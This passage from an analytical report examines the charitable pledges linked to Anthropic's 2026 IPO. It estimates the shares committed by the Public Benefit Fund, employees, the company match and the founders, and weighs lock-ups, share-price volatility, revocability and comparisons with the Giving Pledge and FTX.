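The estimate fell between May and October even though Anthropic had become more valuable. Transformer and Ransohoff had both assumed that the founders owned more of the company than the S-1 later showed. With the correct stake, Ransohoff's calculation would have given about $72 billion instead of $90 billion. The founders' percentage fell again in November because Anthropic issued new shares in the IPO.

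Estimates of employee giving rose in dollars but fell as a share of the company. Ransohoff's May estimate of $60 billion was 6.7% of Anthropic at the valuation she used, while TechCrunch's $76 billion for gifts and match together is 4.7%. Much of the apparent growth in employee giving during 2026 therefore came from the rising share price, and outsiders still can't tell how many more shares employees pledged.

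The price has also been unstable since the listing. The stock opened at $111.50 on 19 November, closed that day at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 two trading days later. Together, the promises cover about 3 billion shares, so each $1 change in the price changes their combined value by about $3 billion.

### Is 20% of the company really committed?

Share counts are a better test of Anthropic's 20% claim than dollar values because they do not change with the market. The table converts TechCrunch's estimates back into shares at $95 per share and compares each part with the 16.9 billion total.

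| | Shares | Part of the company | Value at $83 | Value at $87.64 | Source of the share count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | 5.0% | $70 billion | $74 billion | S-1 |
| Employees' pledges | 242 million | 1.4% | $20 billion | $21 billion | press estimate |
| Anthropic's match | 558 million | 3.3% | $46 billion | $49 billion | press estimate |
| Founders' pledge | 1,348 million | 8.0% | $112 billion | $118 billion | 80% of the holdings in the S-1 |
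| Total | 2,995 million | 17.7% | $248 billion | $262 billion | |

"Roughly 20%" is a fair, if generous, description of the 17.7% total. The difference is about 390 million shares, worth $34 billion at the November price. The total would be 16.6% of the roughly 18 billion shares that existed after the IPO, but Anthropic made its claim before it sold the new stock.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that TechCrunch's figure for employees is too low. Replacing its 4.7% for gifts and match with Ransohoff's 6.7% raises the total to 19.7%. The $20–40 billion range behind her figure, which presumably includes the match, would put the total between 19% and 24%. Anthropic knows how many shares its employees have pledged and could settle the question by publishing the number.

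Without the founders' pledge, no plausible estimate of the employees' pledges brings the total close to 20%. The fund, the employees' pledges and the match add up to 9.7% of the company using TechCrunch's numbers and 11.7% using Ransohoff's. Anthropic's claim is therefore true only if "committed" includes the founders' pledge, which is revocable according to the S-1.

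## After the listing: when the money can move, and what could stop it

Anthropic's employees and founders have pledged far more than they have donated. How much charities receive depends on whether the donors can back out, when they are allowed to sell or donate their shares, and what the shares are worth by then.

### How firmly each promise binds

The table ranks the promises from most to least binding.

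| Promise | Who owns the shares now | Can the donor back out? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares already in a donor-advised fund | the fund's sponsor | no |
| Shares that employees have pledged but not transferred | the employee | not established |
| Public Benefit Fund | a company that Anthropic wholly owns | unclear, as Anthropic controls the fund |
| Founders' pledge | the founders | yes |

A gift to a donor-advised fund is final because the sponsoring charity owns the shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the S-1 exhibits include two irrevocable proxies, in which charities give Dario Amodei the votes attached to their Anthropic shares. He has no claim on the money when the charities sell.

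It is unclear whether an employee can withdraw a pledge before transferring the shares. Anthropic filed the programme's rules with its S-1, but press coverage of them describes the matching ratios and doesn't address withdrawal. One employee wrote that they had made a "legally binding pledge" to give half of their equity to charity. American courts are more willing to enforce a charitable promise if the donor received something in return, and Anthropic's match might count. Neither point establishes what the contract requires. Another forum user thought the pledges were binding because the shares had already moved into donor-advised funds, but in that case they would be completed gifts rather than pledges.

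Even a binding pledge covers only shares the employee ends up owning. Someone who pledges half of a four-year grant and leaves after two years will normally have half as many shares to give.

The Public Benefit Fund is hard to rank because it already holds its shares, but no outside charity has a known claim on them. According to Canelakes, Anthropic has promised more detail in the coming months on how the fund will be governed, but has not said when the fund will start paying out. The fund ranks below employees' pledges here because Anthropic controls both the giver and the recipient.

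The founders can withdraw their pledges at any time. Canelakes quotes the S-1's description of the seven pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients still undecided. *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) puts Clark's stake after the IPO at an estimated $23.3 billion. Fulfilling the pledge would mean giving away about $18.6 billion of that, but Clark could lawfully keep the whole stake. The S-1's cautious wording is weak evidence about the founders' sincerity, because a company's lawyers would want investors to know that such a promise is not a contract.

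### When the shares can move

Most holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, which runs until about 17 May 2027, counting from the prospectus of 18 November 2026. It could end sooner, after Anthropic publishes its results for the first quarter of 2027. Companies usually report those in late April or May, so this would probably shorten the lock-up by only a few weeks.

Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring, so most of the outstanding pledges cannot be fulfilled before then.

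The co-founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, until 18 November 2027, although some of their shares may become available after about 180 days. It could also end early, after the third-quarter results, but companies usually publish those in late October or November, so this would probably free the shares only a few weeks sooner.

When a lock-up ends, donors can give but don't have to. If they give to a donor-advised fund, the money can take years more to reach charities, because these funds have no yearly payout requirement. If a fund's investments don't grow and it pays out 20% of the remaining balance each year, roughly the average that Berger cited, half of a donation will have reached charities after a little over three years. At 10% a year this takes six and a half years, and at 5% more than thirteen.

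Donors may also struggle to decide where to give. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that putting charitable money to work is hard and "not an automatic step". One forum user worried that Anthropic's busy staff would put off their decisions until after AI had transformed the world. Delay would be a particular problem for AI safety, where a grant may be useless if it arrives after the dangerous systems do.

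### The share price

Anthropic's shares have swung widely since trading began on 19 November. They reached $115.10 that day, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*. The following week they fell as low as $73.85, 11% below the IPO price, but had recovered by 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports a high of $123.18 and a close of $119.68 on 3 December.

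The next table shows the value, at these prices, of the roughly 800 million shares in TechCrunch's estimate of employees' gifts and the match, and of the 1.35 billion shares in the founders' pledge.

| | Share price | Employees' gifts and match | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO price, 18 November | $83.00 | $66 billion | $112 billion |
| High on the first day | $115.10 | $92 billion | $155 billion |
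| Low in the week of 23 November | $73.85 | $59 billion | $100 billion |
| Close on 30 November | $106.45 | $85 billion | $143 billion |
| Close on 3 December | $119.68 | $96 billion | $161 billion |

Between the low and the 3 December close, the two promises together gained about $98 billion in value without anyone pledging another share. That is more than twice the $40 billion that Berger expects AI donors to give in a year. The price could fall just as quickly. A charity that budgeted at $123 a share and received the money at $74 would have 40% less than it expected.

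The rally also brought the share price close to the level at which Anthropic's board may first add shares to the Public Benefit Fund. If TechCrunch's baseline is right, that level is about $124.50, which is $1.32 above the 3 December high.

The share price could fall when the lock-ups end. Investors bought 980 million shares in the IPO, about 5% of the company, and many more could come onto the market at once in May 2027. Employees who want to sell before then to protect the value of their gifts mostly can't.

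Even if Anthropic's value fell to $100 billion, a fifteenth of its value at the IPO, the shares in employees' gifts and the match would still be worth more than $4 billion. One forum user put the chance that the AI industry is in a bubble at about 95%, but thought the founders and early employees would remain very rich after a crash. The greater risk may be that donors become less willing to give. An employee whose $10 million had shrunk to less than $700,000 would have good reason to reconsider any pledge that was not binding.

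### Will the donors change their minds?

The closest precedent for the founders' promise is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Its signatories publicly promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills, but nothing compels them to. A 2025 review by the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found that Laura and John Arnold were the only living original American signatories who had already given away half. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, eight had kept the promise.

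Living signatories can still keep the promise in their wills, so the figure for them is less damning than it looks. The record of those who died is harder to excuse, because almost two-thirds missed a target lower than the 80% that Anthropic's founders have set themselves.

The founders' pledge also has no known deadline. A founder who gave away 10% of their remaining shares each year would need about 15 years to give away 80%. It would take more than a century at 1.5% a year, the rate Reich described as the upper end for wealthy Americans.

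Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thinks AI donors' belief that their technology brings both "extreme peril" and great promise should make them act with more urgency than earlier donors. Adam Nash, whose company Daffy stands to gain, likewise says people working in AI "are giving now".

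Forum users disagree about whether sudden wealth makes people less generous. One expected most people to become more selfish and find reasons to keep money they had meant to give away, and could think of few people under 40 who had donated millions after a windfall. Another said they had found it easier to give a larger share as their wealth grew. The employee who described a binding pledge of half their equity expected to donate most of the rest.

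The match gives employees a more dependable reason to keep their pledges than good intentions do. If an early employee dropped a $5 million pledge, they would keep about $3.15 million after tax, and charities would lose $20 million. The founders probably lack this incentive, since the match does not seem to apply to them. Breaking their promise could still damage their reputations, and the S-1 has made that promise much harder to forget.

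### Why giving need not cost the founders control

Founders of technology companies often keep their shares because selling or donating them would mean giving up votes. Anthropic has largely removed this reason for delay. Its founders jointly own a company, the Founder LLC, which holds a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes. According to Anthropic, this share has no economic rights and no vote on the directors the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. Its percentage of the other votes stays the same however many ordinary shares the founders give away.

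Sataua reports that a founder needs to keep only 2% of their original Class A stock to continue sharing in that vote. A founder who held 240 million Class A shares would have to keep 4.8 million, worth about $400 million at the IPO price. Fulfilling the 80% pledge would leave that founder with 48 million shares, ten times the minimum.

The arrangement makes the pledge easier to keep. It also means the founders would lose little power by keeping it, though in January Amodei urged the leaders of the AI boom to give power away.

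### How the risk compares with FTX

Charities have planned around a single company's success before. In early 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at FTX launched the FTX Future Fund, which supported AI safety, pandemic prevention and other work on the long-term future. By September it had committed about $160 million. In November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them because Bankman-Fried's trading firm had used the money. FTX filed for bankruptcy within days. The fund's staff resigned, and many of the promised grants were never paid.

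The Anthropic pledges have the same basic weakness as the FTX money. The donors' wealth is concentrated in one volatile asset, and charities are already preparing for the donations. A forum user argued that although the fraud at FTX was unusual, the failure of a young, fast-growing, unprofitable company was predictable, and effective altruists had relied too heavily on its money. Anthropic is also young and fast-growing, and it still reports losses.

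Having thousands of donors protects charities if one donor changes their mind or goes to prison, as Bankman-Fried did. But all these donors hold the same stock, so a fall in its price would shrink every gift they had not yet turned into cash.

In other ways Anthropic is much more secure than FTX was. Sataua reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. As a listed company, Anthropic must publish audited accounts, and investors set a public price for its shares every trading day. FTX was private, and part of its founders' apparent wealth was digital tokens that FTX had created.

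The most important difference for charities is that FTX's creditors could pursue past gifts because customers' money had helped pay for them, whereas Anthropic's employees, as Kaufman pointed out, are giving shares they earned.

### What employees and founders have given so far

The only evidence of employees' gifts by December 2026 is indirect. The best of it comes from the February 2026 tender offer, which Transformer reported. A forum commenter, relying partly on private information, reported that staff sold about $5 billion of stock for themselves, with a limit of $10 million each, and that their donor-advised funds sold another $250 million.

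Employees' funds therefore raised only $1 for every $20 that staff took in cash. The commenter wrote that staff had wanted their funds to sell more, but that rules set by Anthropic or the funds' sponsor prevented it. The sales show that some employees had completed their gifts well before the IPO. Waiting might have raised more money. If the buyers paid a price based on Anthropic's $380 billion valuation, the same shares would have been worth three or four times as much at the IPO.

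Weinberg reported a $660 million expense for the six months to March 2026. If all of it was for matching shares, and Anthropic recorded it as employees completed their gifts, those gifts were worth between $220 million (if every gift earned the 3-to-1 match) and $660 million (if every gift earned 1-to-1).

Dario Amodei is the clearest case among the founders. His gifts to donor-advised funds were worth about $550 million at the 3 December close. At least one co-founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, which would add to the total, but Pollard's report gives no name or amount.

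Several donations that made the news in 2026 came from the company and do not count towards either pledge. Canelakes lists $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits through the San Francisco Foundation, $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for Claude Corps, a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits. Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but Canelakes classes that gift as policy spending rather than charity.

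Sponsors of donor-advised funds do not have to publish what each account has paid out, so it is unknown how much of the employees' and founders' money has reached working charities.
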